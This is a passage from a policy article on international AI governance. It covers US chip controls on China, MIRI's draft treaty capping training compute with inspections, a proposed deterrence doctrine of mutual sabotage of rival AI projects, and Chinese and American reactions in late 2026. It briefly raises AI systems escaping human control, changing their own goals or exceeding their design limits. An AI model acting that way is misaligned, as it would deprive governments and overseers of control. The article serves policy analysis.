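China is a different case, because Washington already restricts its access to chips without offering to lift the restrictions in return for oversight. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own. If so, access to American chips is becoming a weaker incentive for China to accept oversight. But he also thinks the Chinese companies are probably many years behind. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry was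 still complaining about American limits on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, so Beijing evidently still wants access to both.

An offer to relax the controls could therefore have some effect if China could rely on it. China opened its auditors' files because it could expect the delisting threat to end when it complied. It would have less reason to open its laboratories if it expected the chip controls to stay regardless. The objection in Washington is that chips sold as a reward could later train military systems, and the seller could not take back what the buyer had learned from using them. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres would partly address this, because the supplier could cut off access, though the restrictions of 16 November move away from this approach.

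### An inspectorate with limits on training

The most demanding proposal comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would work roughly as follows:

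1. The United States and China lead a coalition that other states can join.
2. Members ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.
3. They move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing.
4. They ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify.
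5. They put growing pressure on a state that continues dangerous development, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and ending, if necessary, in sabotage or force.

The ceiling is one-tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would stop all the leading developers from training successors to their models in the usual way. People could keep using existing models.

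The United States and China would enforce the draft treaty's limits against each other. Each would have inspectors in the other's data centres and could resume its own training if it found a breach, which is the punishment in the two-state game. Each could also threaten harsher measures. The draft is strongest against third countries, since hardly any government could resist a joint American and Chinese demand. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it relies on the strongest states to police the rest, but it does not exempt them from the limits.

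The main technical objection is that counting chips does not reveal improvements in training methods. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a computing ceiling that is safe today may be too high in a few years. The ban on research is meant to slow this down, but a government could hide a few dozen researchers much more easily than a large data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI could undermine their limits. They reply that tracking new chips is feasible because very few factories make the leading ones, and that verification should combine several methods, including interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

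The political objection is more serious. According to the draft itself, the will for such an agreement does not yet exist. If governments see superintelligence as a prize, accepting the limits would mean giving up the payoff of 18 in the two-state game. They would sign only if they came to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, which could happen after a disaster. Having a draft ready would then save time, even if no government wants it now.

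### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They think no great power would let another gain permanent superiority through AI. A threatened state would first spy on its rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centres with cyber weapons or, as a last resort, missiles. Since each side expects this, neither should try to race ahead. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

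In the two-state game, sabotage makes cheating less attractive. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery and a decisive lead at stake, cheating was worth 108 and honesty 100. If discovery also brought an attack that cost the cheater 20 points a year later, cheating would be worth 99, slightly less than honesty, and the agreement would hold.

Enforcement against the United States would then fall mainly to China, and vice versa. It wouldn't need a committee's vote, so nobody could veto it. But an attack by either country on the other could start a war between nuclear powers, so each government may doubt that the other would carry one out. It's also hard to know when to attack. A nuclear test is easy to detect, but a model might cross an important threshold without any visible change to the data centre. A government could misread the evidence and bomb a harmless project, or wait for certainty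 and act too late.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the capacity for sabotage already exists, so governments can only choose how well to manage it. They recommend agreeing on how each side would respond to particular actions, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection so that neither side attacks out of ignorance. Inspection matters most for oversight, because fear of an attack could give a government a reason to open its facilities. Experience in Iran is not encouraging, though, because inspectors have had less access there since the bombing.

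Wang has since put more emphasis on the danger from AI itself. VOA reports that in an essay published on 22 November, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Sabotage can deter a government that wants a powerful system, but it offers no protection if the government's own system has escaped.

### Proposals of late 2026

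Most treaty proposals come from researchers, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of frontier developers also began to call for international restraint. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put cooperation between countries after the steps companies could take at home. That order makes some sense, because an American government that can verify what its own developers are doing has something to offer China. But it also lets every company wait, because Amodei's argument for pacing depends on rivals slowing down too.

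On 30 November Amodei and Altman published essays arguing for more caution, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Chinese experts responded within days at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most and that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests of their own set the pace. His suspicion is understandable, because a pause called by the leading developers would keep them ahead.

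Gong did favour treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agreed that AI systems had begun to help improve their successors, so the disagreement was more about whether to slow down than about whether the danger exists. Advisers do not decide Chinese policy, but nothing Xi has said publicly suggests he would go further than they did.

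Chinese commentators have been more specific than either government about the incident channel. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two countries should use the November dialogue to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report (华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It attributed the lack of detail in September to a shortage of time. Abiri wants the next round to also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

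A penalty for failing to report would be the first in any US–China agreement on AI. The obvious penalty, as under New START, is for each side to withhold its own reports if the other does. That would be easy to carry out, but it would leave both governments less informed, and a government that had just hidden an incident might not much mind losing the other's reports.

American opinion is more divided than the administration's position suggests. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Days later Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they cannot make a treaty alone, because a president must negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

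Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first and build trust with China while Washington was slow. California has signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities, and many leading American AI developers are based in the state. Under the US Constitution, however, a state cannot make a treaty and needs the consent of Congress for a binding agreement with a foreign power. California could require its developers to report incidents and compare its methods with those of Chinese regulators, but it could not promise Beijing access to any model.
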